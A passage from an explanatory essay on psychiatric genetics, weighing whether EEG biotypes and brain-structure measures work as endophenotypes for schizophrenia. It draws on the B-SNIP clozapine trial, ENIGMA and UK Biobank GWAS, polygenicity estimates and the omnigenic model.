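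This is weak evidence that clozapine suits Biotype 1. If the drug raises background activity in everyone, people who start low will move towards normal and people who start high will move away from it, whatever happens to their symptoms. The patients were also already on clozapine when B-SNIP recorded the EEGs used to assign their biotypes, so the drug may have affected the assignments.

B-SNIP's researchers designed a randomised trial to test whether a patient's biotype predicts their response to clozapine. According to MedPath's copy of the registry entry, *Antipsychotic Response to Clozapine in B-SNIP Biotype-1 (Clozapine)*, they plan to screen 524 people and enrol 320 from Biotypes 1 and 2. Within each biotype, patients receive either clozapine or risperidone, a standard antipsychotic, and neither they nor their doctors know which. The main outcome is the change in symptoms between weeks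 4 and 18. The researchers predict that more than half of Biotype 1 patients will benefit more from clozapine than from a standard drug, and that Biotype 2 patients won't.

Including Biotype 2 makes the trial a test of biotypes. If clozapine beat risperidone equally in both groups, the trial would only confirm that clozapine is a good drug. But comparing clozapine's advantage between the two groups takes many patients. With 80 in each of the four arms, that advantage would have to be roughly 0.6 standard deviations larger in Biotype 1 than in Biotype 2 for the trial to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and dropouts will reduce that chance.

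The trial began in March 2022 and has no results yet. DataLookout's *CLOZAPINE Response in Biotype-1*, which tracks changes to the registry, lists it as still recruiting. In May 2026 the researchers moved the expected completion date from April 2026 to April 2027.

Biotypes will also have to compete with a much cheaper guide, which is whether a patient's first drug worked. In a 2026 trial by Li and colleagues, summarised by epocrates, patients in a first episode of psychosis were selected without an EEG, because they had not responded to one antipsychotic, and were switched to another. Clozapine helped 62.5 per cent of those who took it, compared with 44.7 per cent for amisulpride and 31.7 per cent for olanzapine.

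*Volume and Tempo*, a B-SNIP paper from May 2026, argues that biotypes account for other biological findings better than diagnoses do. They do so for EEG measures and relatives' cognition, though both are closely related to the measures used in the clustering. The advantage is very small for brain structure and remains a prediction for treatment.

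## Brain structure measured in tens of thousands of people

COGS and B-SNIP had to bring people into a laboratory for tests that few other centres run, which kept their samples to a few thousand. Brain structure is easier to study on a large scale. Hospitals and universities take MRI scans for studies of dementia, depression and normal ageing, and a researcher can measure the hippocampus in any of these scans. The measurements are also precise and often highly heritable.

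Brain structure also meets several endophenotype criteria. Franke and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which patients with schizophrenia had, on average, a smaller hippocampus, amygdala and thalamus than healthy people. In other studies, patients' healthy parents, siblings and children also had a smaller hippocampus.

### Pooling scans and genotypes

ENIGMA (Enhancing NeuroImaging Genetics through Meta-Analysis) began in December 2009, largely with existing scans. Each site measures its own scans by a shared protocol, tests every genetic variant for association with each brain measure, and sends in the results, not the scans or the DNA. A central team averages each variant's effect across the sites, giving more weight to more precise estimates. *The ENIGMA Consortium* reported 70 institutions and 12,826 people by 2014, plus 12,171 people from a partner consortium, CHARGE, to check the findings.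 A later search for variants associated with measures of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, included 51,665 people from 60 cohorts, according to *Exploring cerebrospinal fluid metabolites, cognitive function, and brain atrophy*. Scanners and samples differ between sites, which adds noise and can hide small effects.

UK Biobank, a British health study, scans its volunteers to a single protocol. *Genetic Correlation Between Brain Imaging Phenotypes and Externalizing Behavior* (Wei and Peng, 2026) used a public resource built from these scans, which gives GWAS results for 3,935 brain measures. The main search had 22,138 participants and the replication another 11,086. *Largest genetic study of brain structure identifies how the brain is organised* (NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre, 2023) reports that a Cambridge team combined UK Biobank scans of over 32,000 adults with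 scans of over 4,000 American children and linked more than 4,000 variants to the structure of the cortex. The earlier Minnesota project, with 17 measures and nearly 5,000 people, had found one doubtful variant.

### The first variants

Jason Stein and colleagues published ENIGMA's first genetic associations in 2012. *Neuroimaging genomics in psychiatry* describes two of them, from a sample of about 8,000 people. A variant in the gene HMGA2 was associated with intracranial volume, the space inside the skull, and a variant between genes was associated with hippocampal volume. CHARGE replicated the hippocampal result in over 9,000 people.

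According to the abstract, quoted in the blog post *Common variant for “IQ gene”?*, the hippocampal finding drew on 21,151 people in all and had a p-value of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. By the power rule given earlier, these figures imply that the variant explains about 0.3 per cent of the variance. The effect is very small, but it replicated, unlike almost all of the variants in the earlier sections.

Munafò and Flint cited the study as evidence against large effects, but misreported it when they wrote that one variant "explains just 0.58%" of intracranial volume and took 21,151 people to find. The sample of 21,151 was for the hippocampal variant, and 0.58 per cent is the average difference in intracranial volume for each copy of the HMGA2 variant (about 9 millilitres out of 1,500), not the share of variance it explains. If the standard deviation of intracranial volume is about a tenth of the average,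 each copy changes it by 0.058 standard deviations. With both versions equally common, the variant explains about 0.17 per cent of the variance (2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.058²), which supports their argument better than 0.58 per cent does.

Larger samples revealed more variants, with effects of about the same size. *ENIGMA and global neuroscience*, a review of the project's first decade, reports over 200 regions of the genome that influence brain measures. Each explains between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the variance, and together they explain up to 20 per cent.

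### Are brain measures genetically simpler?

Stein also co-wrote the most direct test of the assumption behind endophenotypes. *Evaluating brain structure traits as endophenotypes using polygenicity and discoverability* (Matoba, Love and Stein, 2020) compared 91 sets of GWAS results. Of these, 77 were for brain structure, covering the surface area and thickness of the whole cortex and of 34 regions within it, and the volumes of seven deeper structures. The rest covered psychiatric disorders, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, smoking and drinking, cognition, height and body mass index.

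Larger studies find more significant variants, so counting them would not have compared the traits fairly. Matoba's team used a mixture model to estimate how many variants influence each trait, including those that no study has yet detected. The model covers about 1.07 million common variants and assumes that most have no effect. The z values of those variants differ from zero only by chance, so they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The other variants have real effects, drawn from a second bell curve, or from two more if one fits badly. A few large effects would make a handful of z values extreme and leave most ordinary, whereas thousands of tiny effects would slightly widen the whole distribution. The team fitted the model by finding the number and size of effects that best reproduce the published z values.

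The total surface area of the cortex involved an estimated 9,949 variants, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6,552 to 13,346. At the time, researchers had linked 20 regions of the genome to it. Estimates for the surface area of single cortical regions ranged from 2,365 to 10,791 variants. As a group, the surface area measures involved fewer variants than cortical thickness or the volumes of deeper brain structures.

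Ten thousand variants is far more than the handful that Gottesman and Gould hoped for, but the disorders generally had even more. The table gives the false discovery rate (FDR) for each comparison between cortical structure and a disorder. The FDR works like a p-value corrected for the number of comparisons, and a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Compared with cortical structure | More variants? (FDR) | Smaller effects? (FDR) |
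|---|---|---|
| All the disorders together | 0.006 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Depression | 0.01 | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Schizophrenia | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| ADHD | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Autism | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Matoba and colleagues also projected how many people a GWAS would need before its significant variants explained at least 99 per cent of the heritability due to common variants. They estimated about 8 million for total surface area, 8.65 million for average thickness and over 20 million for depression. They concluded that brain structure offers the greater statistical power expected of an endophenotype.

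This is the best evidence in favour of the original hope, but much of it depends on depression. When the team left depression out, the difference in effect size between cortical structure and the other disorders was no longer significant (FDR = 0.33). The effects of variants on depression may look unusually small because the data included a broad definition of depression as well as the clinical diagnosis, and a loose definition dilutes the effect of each variant. But the studies of autism and ADHD were much smaller than those of depression, so the model could have missed real differences there.

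The imaging samples were also smaller, averaging 32,512 people for cortical surface area compared with 193,640 for the behavioural traits, and small samples tend to exaggerate effects. Matoba's team checked for this by running the model on successive schizophrenia studies, whose effective sample sizes rose from 31,000 to 99,000. The estimated effects shrank as the studies grew, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Some of the advantage of brain measures may therefore disappear as imaging samples grow.

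Even if the whole advantage is real, it doesn't make the search cheaper, because all 8 million people would need an MRI scan.

### Schizophrenia and brain volume

A trait with simpler genetics is useful to psychiatry only if it shares genetic influences with a disorder. Franke and colleagues, whose comparison of effect sizes was discussed with COMT, mainly set out to test whether brain structure shares genetic influences with schizophrenia. They compared GWAS results for schizophrenia with ENIGMA's results for intracranial volume and seven structures inside the brain, including the hippocampus.

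The first step was to estimate genetic correlations between schizophrenia and brain volumes. If the variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia also tended to shrink the hippocampus, the correlation between risk and hippocampal volume would be negative. None of the eight correlations differed significantly from zero. The same kind of analysis easily detects the genetic overlap between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

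The team then ranked 172,652 variants by the strength of their association with each trait and measured how closely the rankings agreed. As a control, they compared the rankings for two presumably unrelated traits, hippocampal volume and the pattern of whorls on the thumb. The rankings for schizophrenia and the brain volumes agreed about as closely as the control rankings did.

Tests of individual variants gave no more support. None of the eight variants then known to affect brain volume was associated with schizophrenia. Of 128 known schizophrenia variants, one was associated with a brain volume after correction for multiple tests. The version linked to a smaller hippocampus slightly lowers the risk of schizophrenia, even though patients have smaller hippocampi on average than other people.

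Franke's group had only 11,840 scans, so they could have missed weak correlations, and they had not looked at the cortex. Four years later, ENIGMA's cortical results were available, but Matoba and colleagues still knew of no significant genetic correlation between schizophrenia and any measure of brain structure. They thought the traits in their study were unlikely to help explain the disorder.

Polygenic scores suggest there may be a weak connection. According to *Polygenic risk for schizophrenia and subcortical brain anatomy*, earlier studies had found no association between genetic risk for schizophrenia and the volume of these deeper structures. But *Grey and white matter microstructure is associated with polygenic risk for schizophrenia* found that, in a general population sample, people at higher genetic risk had a smaller hippocampus. This agrees with the findings in patients and relatives,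 and antipsychotic drugs, which also affect hippocampal volume, can't explain it. The result is compatible with a genetic correlation too small for Franke's group to detect.

### Shared variants that push in different directions

Two traits can share many variants and still have a genetic correlation near zero, if the variants that push both traits in the same direction cancel out those that push them in opposite directions.

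Stauffer, Bethlehem and colleagues (2023), in *The genetic relationships between brain structure and schizophrenia*, looked for shared genes in far larger samples than Franke's group had. They measured surface area, thickness and the density of nerve fibres in 180 areas of the cortex, using 36,843 scans, and compared the genetics of these measures with a schizophrenia GWAS of 69,369 patients and 236,642 controls. Of 587 genes associated with schizophrenia, 61 were also associated with at least one cortical measure, significantly more than expected by chance. Many of the 61 are close neighbours, including a dozen in one stretch of chromosome 17, so they can't be counted as separate findings. Across the whole genome, the overlap was modest, with 3 to 6 per cent of the genetic variation in the cortical measures covarying with the genetics of schizophrenia. The gene scores measure the strength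 of an association, not whether the gene raises or lowers risk.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Shared genetic architecture of cortical morphology and psychiatric disorders*, applied another mixture model to the cortex and six disorders. They estimated that 1,651 variants influence total cortical surface area, compared with 6,079 to 11,190 for the disorders. Matoba's figure for surface area was six times higher, partly because Zhang's model counts only the variants needed to explain 90 per cent of the heritability, so the two sets of counts can't be mixed. The variance of the effects was also about five times larger for surface area than for schizophrenia. By these estimates, brain structure is clearly simpler genetically than the disorders, though the imaging sample was again much smaller than most of the psychiatric ones.

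About 94 per cent of the variants for surface area also influenced schizophrenia, but those that increased surface area were about as likely to raise the risk as to lower it. The same was true for surface area with autism and bipolar disorder, and for cortical thickness with all six disorders. Between the disorders themselves, Zhang's team found that 79 per cent of shared variants on average had effects in the same direction. *Mapping genetic convergence across brain structure, mental health, and cardiometabolic disease* also found a large genetic overlap but a low genetic correlation between schizophrenia and cortical thickness.

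A simplified calculation shows why such a trait reveals little about a disorder. Suppose that all the variants for a trait have effects of equal size, and likewise for the disorder. If c is the proportion of shared variants that push both in the same direction, then:

genetic correlation = [shared variants ÷ √(trait variants × disorder variants)] × (2c − 1)

Suppose 1,650 variants influence a brain measure, and all of them are among the 8,000 that influence a disorder. If every shared variant affected both traits in the same direction, the genetic correlation would be 0.45. If 79 per cent did, it would be 0.26, and if half did, it would be zero. Then people at high genetic risk would have brains of average size, and measuring the brain would give no information about their inherited risk, even though every variant that influences the measure also influences the disorder.

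The calculation also shows that a trait with simpler genetics reveals less about the genetics of the disorder. Even with perfect agreement in direction, 1,650 variants are only about a fifth of the disorder's 8,000, and a trait with fewer variants would account for less. Endophenotype researchers wanted a trait that had much simpler genetics than the disorder and also revealed most of the disorder's genetics, but a single trait can't do both if the variants' effects are roughly equal in size.

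The shared variants could still help to identify genes, since nearly all variants that affect surface area also appear to affect schizophrenia. But the model only estimates how many variants the two traits share, so confirming any particular variant and the direction of its effect requires a large study of patients.

The pattern is not clearly more consistent in smaller areas of the brain. Zhang's team found 12 regions of the genome associated with all six disorders and with the surface area of some part of the cortex, but in nine of them the same variant enlarged some parts and shrank others. One of the exceptions affected only the primary visual cortex and part of the posterior cingulate, an area towards the back of the brain. Stauffer and colleagues had also singled out a posterior cingulate area, as a possible cause of schizophrenia, but the two studies used largely the same scans, so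 they don't independently confirm each other. In Zhang's results, the version of the variant associated with less surface area in these parts was also associated with a lower risk of all six disorders, again the opposite of what patients' smaller brains would suggest.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that broad measures of the cortex are "unlikely to serve as endophenotypes for psychiatric disorders".

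### Larger searches and other disorders

ADHD and depression fit the endophenotype idea better than schizophrenia does. In Zhang's analysis, only 24 per cent of the variants shared by ADHD and surface area, and 38 per cent of those shared by depression and surface area, affected both in the same direction. Variants that raise the risk of these disorders therefore tend to go with a smaller cortex.

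García-Marín, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic analysis of intracranial and subcortical brain volumes yields polygenic scores*, found the same for ADHD and intracranial volume. In the largest genetic study of these volumes yet, they identified 254 regions of the genome linked to them, using data from 74,898 people in 19 countries. The effects of variants were fairly consistent between two halves of the UK Biobank participants, each with about 18,000 people, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.84. Of the deeper structures, the hippocampus had the simplest genetics, with about 1,000 variants, and the thalamus had the most complex, with about 2,600.

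All common variants together account for 35 per cent of the variance in brainstem volume, a figure the abstract wrongly attributes to the 254 regions. Polygenic scores based on the team's results explained between 2.1 and 8.5 per cent of the variance in brain volumes among American children of European ancestry. This is still far more than any genetic score explained for eye tracking or the other laboratory tests.

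García-Marín's group also looked for genetic correlations with 22 other traits. Parkinson's disease had the most correlations, with larger volumes linked to higher risk. ADHD was the only major psychiatric disorder with a significant correlation.

When researchers do find correlations between brain structure and psychiatric disorders, they are small. A 2025 study of the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain, *The Genetic Architecture of the Human Corpus Callosum and its Subregions*, reports genetic correlations of −0.11 with ADHD and −0.10 with bipolar disorder. Squaring a genetic correlation gives the share of genetic variance that two traits have in common, which here is about 1 per cent. *Association between polygenic risk for Major Depression and brain structure* analysed 50,975 people and found that a genetic risk for depression one standard deviation above average was associated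 with an intracranial volume 0.017 standard deviations below average. This association accounts for 0.03 per cent of the variance in volume, and it was statistically significant only because the sample was so large.

A March 2026 study of 33,861 UK Biobank participants is more encouraging, judging by its title, *Brain patterns linked to neuropsychiatric genetic risk mirror those seen in disease*. Such a resemblance would suggest that some brain differences in patients come from inherited risk and not from the illness or its treatment. However, the resemblance is in which parts of the brain differ, and very small differences can form the same pattern as large ones.

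The new evidence suggests that the Minnesota group's claim that endophenotypes are no simpler genetically than disorders is too strong for brain structure. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, a June 2026 review, still recommends endophenotypes, partly because genetic effects tend to be larger on traits closer to the genes. The estimates from Matoba's and Zhang's groups give this reason some support.

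The advantage is not nearly large enough for small studies to detect individual variants. The same review reports that UK Biobank has now scanned 100,000 people, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a variant that explains 0.04 per cent of the variance. By Zhang's estimates, the average variant for total surface area explains about 0.015 per cent, and finding it would take about 275,000 scans. If Matoba's count of variants is closer to the truth, it would take about 1.5 million. Scans on that scale would reveal a great deal about how the brain grows, but for schizophrenia they would mostly give a more precise estimate of a genetic correlation that already appears to be close to zero.

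## Why intermediate traits are polygenic too

Cortical surface area, the P300 and the QT interval are very different traits, yet each depends on a great many variants. Few geneticists would have predicted this in 2003, because nobody knew how many genes influenced any common trait. A 1989 review, quoted in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues, 2021), left open whether most genetic variation in a trait came from 5 to 20 places in the genome or from 100 or more. In 1999, a study of siblings with autism concluded that at least 15 places were probably involved, a prediction that *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) calls strikingly high for its time. If a whole disorder might involve only 15 genes, it was reasonable to hope that a single laboratory trait would involve two or three.

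### The genetics of schizophrenia

Researchers now have a fairly good outline of the genetics of schizophrenia itself. The main source for common variants is *Mapping genomic loci implicates genes and synaptic biology in schizophrenia* (2022), a GWAS by Trubetskoy and colleagues that found 342 significant variants at 287 loci, or separate places in the genome. These findings are much more dependable than those of the candidate-gene era. Of 128 associations that the same consortium reported in 2014, only one lost its support in the larger 2022 sample. *Biological insights into schizophrenia from ancestrally diverse populations* (January 2026), a study of American veterans, added more than 100 loci.

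Geneticists usually express a variant's effect on a disorder as an odds ratio, the odds of illness in people with the variant divided by the odds in people without it. *Whole-exome sequencing analysis identifies risk genes for schizophrenia* gives an average odds ratio of 1.06 for the 287 loci. A variant of that size raises a risk of 1 per cent to about 1.06 per cent.

Rare variants can have much larger effects. Some are deletions or duplications of a stretch of DNA, like the deletion at 15q13.3. Others damage a single protein, and researchers find these by sequencing the coding parts of every gene. Any one damaging change may be unique to a family, so they count all such changes in each gene and test whether patients have more than controls. The SCHEMA consortium did this in 2022 with 24,248 patients, 97,322 controls and 3,402 trios of a patient and both parents. It linked ten genes to schizophrenia,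 and *The molecular pathology of schizophrenia* reports odds ratios above 10 for six of them.

*Analysis of Rare Coding Variation Identifies New Genetic Contributors to Schizophrenia* (Sealock, Dowd and colleagues, 2026) expanded the search to 87,959 patients and 150,587 controls and found 16 genes, plus another 24 at a more lenient threshold. The 16 include six of SCHEMA's ten genes. The other four, including the glutamate receptor gene GRIN2A, did not meet the strict threshold this time, although the common variants found by Trubetskoy and colleagues separately support GRIN2A.

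| Kind of variant | Found so far | Odds ratios | Share of variance in liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common variants | 287 loci by 2022, over 100 more in 2026 | 1.04 to 1.23 for the 287 | 24%, including variants not yet found |
| Rare deletions and duplications | 13 | 1.8 to 81.2 | About 5%, together with the row below |
| Ultra-rare damage to one protein | 16 genes | About 2 to 50 for SCHEMA's genes | See above |

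The damaging mutations are schizophrenia's closest equivalent to the mutations that cause long QT syndrome. But an odds ratio of 10 raises a 1 per cent risk to only about 9 per cent, so most carriers would never develop schizophrenia. Half of the 40 genes in Sealock's study are also linked to developmental delay, autism or bipolar disorder. Because so few people carry these mutations, they account for little of the inherited risk in the population.

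Common variants account for more, but each contributes very little. In Trubetskoy's study, a polygenic score limited to the significant variants explained 2.4 per cent of the variance in liability, or less than 0.01 per cent per variant. At that rate, about 3,000 variants would be needed to reach the 24 per cent that all common variants explain. The real number must be higher, since undetected variants tend to have smaller effects than those already found.

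### Does each process have simple genetics?

Gottesman and Gould's idea that a diagnosis combines many simpler processes could explain why so many genetic variants are associated with schizophrenia. But Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can't account for tens of thousands of variants unless the processes are highly polygenic themselves.

Researchers tested the idea on the blood levels of three substances, which are about as simple as human traits can be. Urate is a waste product that the kidneys clear, IGF-1 is a protein that carries growth hormone's signal, and testosterone is a hormone. Biologists already knew most of the genes that make, move or break down each one. The researchers ran GWAS in about 300,000 UK Biobank participants, analyzing men and women separately for testosterone.

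The strongest results were easy to interpret. For urate, six of the ten strongest signals were next to genes for kidney transporters, the proteins that move urate between blood and urine. Of the ten genes known to take part in this transport, eight had a significant variant nearby. Nobody has found results this clear for brain-wave or eye-movement traits.

Yet the known pathways explained only about a tenth of the heritability due to common variants, excluding one variant with a major effect on urate. The rest came from variants scattered across the genome, and the team conservatively estimated that there were around 10,000 of them for each substance. Matoba and colleagues estimated about the same number for the surface area of the cortex, so the level of a single molecule with well-understood biology can be as polygenic as a measure of the whole brain.

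### The omnigenic model

Jonathan Pritchard, who worked on the urate study, had earlier proposed an explanation with Boyle and Li. They started from evidence that the genetic signal is spread widely across the genome. Between 71 and 100 per cent of genome segments one million DNA letters long contribute to the heritability of schizophrenia. For height, they estimated that more than 100,000 variants have independent effects, and that the typical variant is associated with a difference of 0.14 millimetres.

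The signal was also surprisingly unspecific. Variants near genes with an obvious role in neurons contributed only slightly more than variants near other genes. The clearest difference was between genes active in the brain and genes active only in other tissues, which contributed little or nothing. Larger samples have revealed somewhat more specificity. The consortium's 2014 schizophrenia GWAS found no functional category of genes that stood out significantly, whereas Trubetskoy's group found 24 of 7,315, all related to neurons.

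Boyle and colleagues proposed that a modest number of "core" genes affect a disease directly, while all the other genes active in the relevant cells are "peripheral" and affect it only by influencing the core genes. Cells regulate their genes through dense networks, in which the product of one gene changes the activity of others. In many networks, a few steps connect almost any two points. If gene networks share this "small world" property, a variant that alters almost any active gene will slightly alter some core gene. Each such effect is tiny, but peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more. Boyle and colleagues called the model "omnigenic" because it implies that nearly every active gene affects the disease.

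Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, turned this into equations. They define a core gene as one whose product affects the trait without acting through the regulation of another gene. If a trait has M core genes, its value in one person is:

trait = average + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γ_M x_M + other influences

Here x₁ is how far the first core gene's activity is above or below average in that person, and γ₁ is how much one unit of that activity changes the trait. Peripheral genes don't appear in the equation because they affect the trait only by changing the x's.

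A variant can change a core gene's activity in two ways. A cis effect comes from a variant close to the gene, often in the DNA that switches it on. A trans effect comes from a variant elsewhere in the genome, usually because it alters another gene whose product regulates this one. Studies of yeast, flies, mice and people put the trans share of the heritability of gene activity at roughly 60 to 90 per cent, and Liu and colleagues use 70. The genetic variance of the trait then has three parts:

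genetic variance = Σ γⱼ² × (cis variance of gene j) + Σ γⱼ² × (trans variance of gene j) + Σ γⱼγₖ × (genetic covariance of genes j and k)

The third sum covers every pair of different core genes, counting each pair in both orders. It matters when the same distant variants raise or lower the expression of two core genes together.

### A worked example

Suppose a trait has 100 core genes with equal effects, and the genetic variance in each gene's activity is 1 unit, of which 0.3 is cis and 0.7 is trans. Summed gene by gene, the cis effects contribute 30 units and the trans effects 70. There are also 100 × 99 = 9,900 covariance terms, so even a weak correlation between the genes adds a lot. The table shows the result for three levels of average genetic correlation, assuming that correlated genes also push the trait in the same direction.

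| Average correlation between core genes | Cis | Trans, separate | Trans, shared | Share of heritability from trans effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.01 | 30 | 70 | 99 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 70 | 990 | 97% |

Peripheral genes therefore account for most of the heritability even when the core genes are independent, and for nearly all of it when the correlation between them is 0.1. Cis effects on different core genes are unrelated and partly cancel out, while the effects of a variant that shifts many core genes together add up.

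It is less certain that real core genes are coordinated in this way. Liu and colleagues cite an average genetic correlation of 0.12 among the 10% of gene pairs with the most closely related activity. But positive and negative correlations were about equally common overall, so the correlations would add up only if their signs happened to match the directions of the genes' effects on the trait.

The genes in this example would also be hard to find. If 10,000 peripheral genes share the trans effects in the last row equally, with one variant acting through each gene, each peripheral gene accounts for about 0.01 per cent of the genetic variance. Each core gene accounts for about 0.03 per cent through its cis variant. If the trait is 50 per cent heritable, a GWAS would need about 290,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given core gene, and about 820,000 for a given peripheral gene.

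A few peripheral genes, which Liu and colleagues call "master regulators", should be easier to detect because they influence many core genes in the same direction. For example, a variant in KLF14 affects the activity of 385 other genes in fat tissue and is associated with a higher risk of type 2 diabetes.

### A brain wave as the output of a network

The P300 is large enough to record from the scalp because many neurons respond at nearly the same moment. Its amplitude must depend on how many neurons respond, how synchronized they are and how strong their connections are, as well as on the folding of the cortex and the thickness of the skull. Many genes could affect each of these directly, and so count as core genes for the P300, while other genes active in the same cells could act through those core genes. The electrode records the combined effect of all these genes, so although it measures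 something closer to biology than a psychiatrist's interview does, the measurement is no closer to any particular gene.

The omnigenic model also implies that a process underlying a disorder can be influenced by as many genes as the disorder itself. If schizophrenia had 1,000 core genes, 100 of them might directly affect a certain brain wave, and another 10,000 peripheral genes might be active in the same neurons. The other 900 core genes would also be active in those neurons, so they could act as peripheral genes for the wave. About 11,000 genes could then influence the wave, the same number as for the disorder. By Gottesman and Gould's reasoning, the wave should have only a tenth as many genes as the disorder.

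The simpler trait would still have an advantage because, with fewer core genes, each would account for a larger share of its genetic variance. If the genes are independent, each would account for 0.3 per cent of the genetic variance for the wave, compared with 0.03 per cent for the disorder. This fits the evidence that genetic effects are somewhat larger for brain structure than for psychiatric disorders, and it fits the much clearer results for urate.

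The model also predicts that if two traits depend on the same cells but have different core genes, many of the same variants will affect both. The direction of a variant's effect on one trait will be unrelated to its direction on the other. Boyle and colleagues call this "network pleiotropy". It would produce the pattern described earlier for cortical surface area and schizophrenia, which share a great many variants but have a genetic correlation near zero.

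### Is ordinary polygenicity enough?

Some geneticists thought the model added little. Visscher (2017), in *Challenges in understanding common disease*, wrote that he did not understand the "fuss", since quantitative geneticists had known for years that common diseases were highly polygenic and that most variants affected several traits. In 2018 Naomi Wray and colleagues argued that ordinary polygenicity was enough to explain the data. On this view, thousands of genes each matter to the brain, and there is no need to sort them into core and peripheral genes.

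Natural selection can also explain much of the pattern. Variants that greatly raise the risk of a severe illness tend to disappear because carriers have fewer children. The variants that remain common mostly have small effects, whichever genes they are in. Liu and colleagues accept this and expect selection to further reduce the contribution of core genes.

In *Omnigenic Model* (2017), a reply to commentaries, Boyle and his co-authors argued that geneticists could no longer expect every risk variant to have a straightforward mechanism, and that hardly anyone had discussed what should replace that expectation. This is a fair point, because "polygenic" only means that many variants affect a trait. It doesn't explain how a variant in a gene with no apparent connection to brain signaling can affect schizophrenia.

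The network explanation remains hard to test because trans effects are small. In blood, Võsa and colleagues found cis effects on 88 per cent of genes. They also tested 10,317 variants linked to some trait and found trans effects for 37 per cent of them, but these replicated less well than the cis effects, partly because some reflected differences in the mix of cells in a sample. Sinnott-Armstrong's group had no adequate data on trans effects in kidney or liver cells, which matter for urate and IGF-1. They showed that known pathways explain little of the heritability, as the model predicts, but not that the rest passes through those pathways.

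Endophenotype researchers don't need to wait for an answer, because if either side is right, a trait that depends on the activity of many neurons will be influenced by many genetic variants. Polygenicity doesn't rule out treatment. Visscher's example is statins, which lower cholesterol and prevent heart disease, although both traits are highly polygenic. Liu and colleagues report that the 57 loci from one GWAS of LDL cholesterol explained only about 20 per cent of its heritability.

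### Where closeness to the gene helps

Variants do have large effects on some traits. The strongest ones for gene expression explain well over 10 per cent of the variance. Chromatin accessibility, or how open a stretch of DNA is to the proteins that switch genes on, is closer still to the DNA, since changing one letter in that stretch can directly affect whether a protein binds there. In fly embryos, *Cis-acting variation is common across regulatory layers but is often buffered* reports that cis effects on chromatin features were more common than trans effects, by 59 to 41 per cent, and that these features were more heritable than gene expression. Samples of a few hundred people are enough to find variants that affect thousands of such stretches.

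Being close to a gene can give a trait a few large genetic effects without reducing the number of small ones. A gene's activity may depend heavily on one variant next to it, but most of its heritability still comes from many trans effects too weak to detect individually. The same is true of IGF-1. The p-value of its strongest variant, 10⁻⁸³⁷ in 317,000 people, implies that this variant explains about 1.2 per cent of the variance. By Iacono's figures, that is at least six times as much as any variant explains for the P300, and a GWAS of about 3,300 people would have had a good chance of finding it. Yet around 10,000 other variants also affect IGF-1.

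Munafò and Flint describe a variant in a group of nicotinic receptor genes (CHRNA5-A3-B4) that explains about 1 per cent of the variance in how many cigarettes smokers have per day. The same variant explains 4 per cent of the variance in levels of cotinine, the main breakdown product of nicotine. A GWAS would need about 4,000 people to detect the effect on cigarettes per day and 1,000 to detect the effect on cotinine.

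Munafò and Flint attribute the difference to better measurement. Smokers vary in how deeply they inhale, so two people who smoke 20 a day can take in very different amounts of nicotine. This variation could account for the whole difference. Suppose the variant affects the number of cigarettes only through nicotine intake, and cotinine measures intake well. If cigarettes and cotinine correlate at 0.5, a variant that explains 4 per cent of the variance in cotinine would explain 1 per cent of the variance in cigarettes (0.5² × 4). In that case cotinine is a better record of the part of smoking that the receptor influences, rather than a genetically simpler trait.

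Better measurement would raise the share of variance that variants explain much less for the P300. Random error can't be heritable, so if genes account for 65 per cent of the variance in the P300, error accounts for at most 35 per cent. Removing all of it would multiply the share that any variant explains by no more than about 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.65), raising 0.2 per cent to 0.3. For pursuit gain, with a heritability of 0.4 to 0.6, the limit is a factor of about 2.5. Better measurement could make more difference for the P50, because at the 20 per cent heritability that COGS found, the true effects could be up to five times as large as the observed ones.

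Random error is only part of the problem. Skull thickness affects a person's P300 in the same way at every test, so it makes the measure less specific without making it less reliable. Urate and cotinine give clearer results largely because a few proteins control much of what happens to them. To get similarly clear results from a brain wave, researchers would have to isolate one of the mechanisms that contribute to it, and nobody has shown that a few proteins largely control any of those mechanisms.

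### Testing traits against known disease variants

Once GWAS had identified variants reliably associated with psychiatric disorders, researchers could use them to test proposed endophenotypes. If a trait lies between genes and schizophrenia, at least some variants that affect schizophrenia should also affect the trait. Flint, Timpson and Munafò (2014) assessed particular traits this way in *Assessing the utility of intermediate phenotypes for genetic mapping of psychiatric disease* and concluded that intermediate phenotypes are likely to be most valuable for understanding mechanisms.

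Patients with schizophrenia and controls differ by about 0.9 standard deviations on the P50 and on pursuit gain. Under the liability model, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 between each trait and liability to schizophrenia. Even if the trait caused the whole correlation, it would account for only 9 per cent of the variance in liability (0.3²). Schizophrenia is 60 to 80 per cent heritable, so at most about 15 per cent of the inherited risk could pass through the trait. Most schizophrenia variants should therefore have no effect on the trait by that route.

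Variants that did act through the trait would be easier to detect in the trait than in the disorder. A variant that explains 0.008 per cent of the variance in liability would have to explain about 11 times as much of the variance in the trait (1 ÷ 0.09), or roughly 0.09 per cent. Testing one such variant requires about 9,000 people, twice as many as the Minnesota project had but far fewer than the 320,000 in Trubetskoy's study.

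Polygenic scores need smaller samples than tests of single variants because they combine the effects of many variants, but so far they have revealed little about endophenotypes. In *A polygenic risk score analysis of psychosis endophenotypes*, the schizophrenia score's largest association was with the volume of the lateral ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. The score explained 0.4 per cent of the variance in that volume, and the association was not statistically significant.

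## Markers of risk and causes of illness

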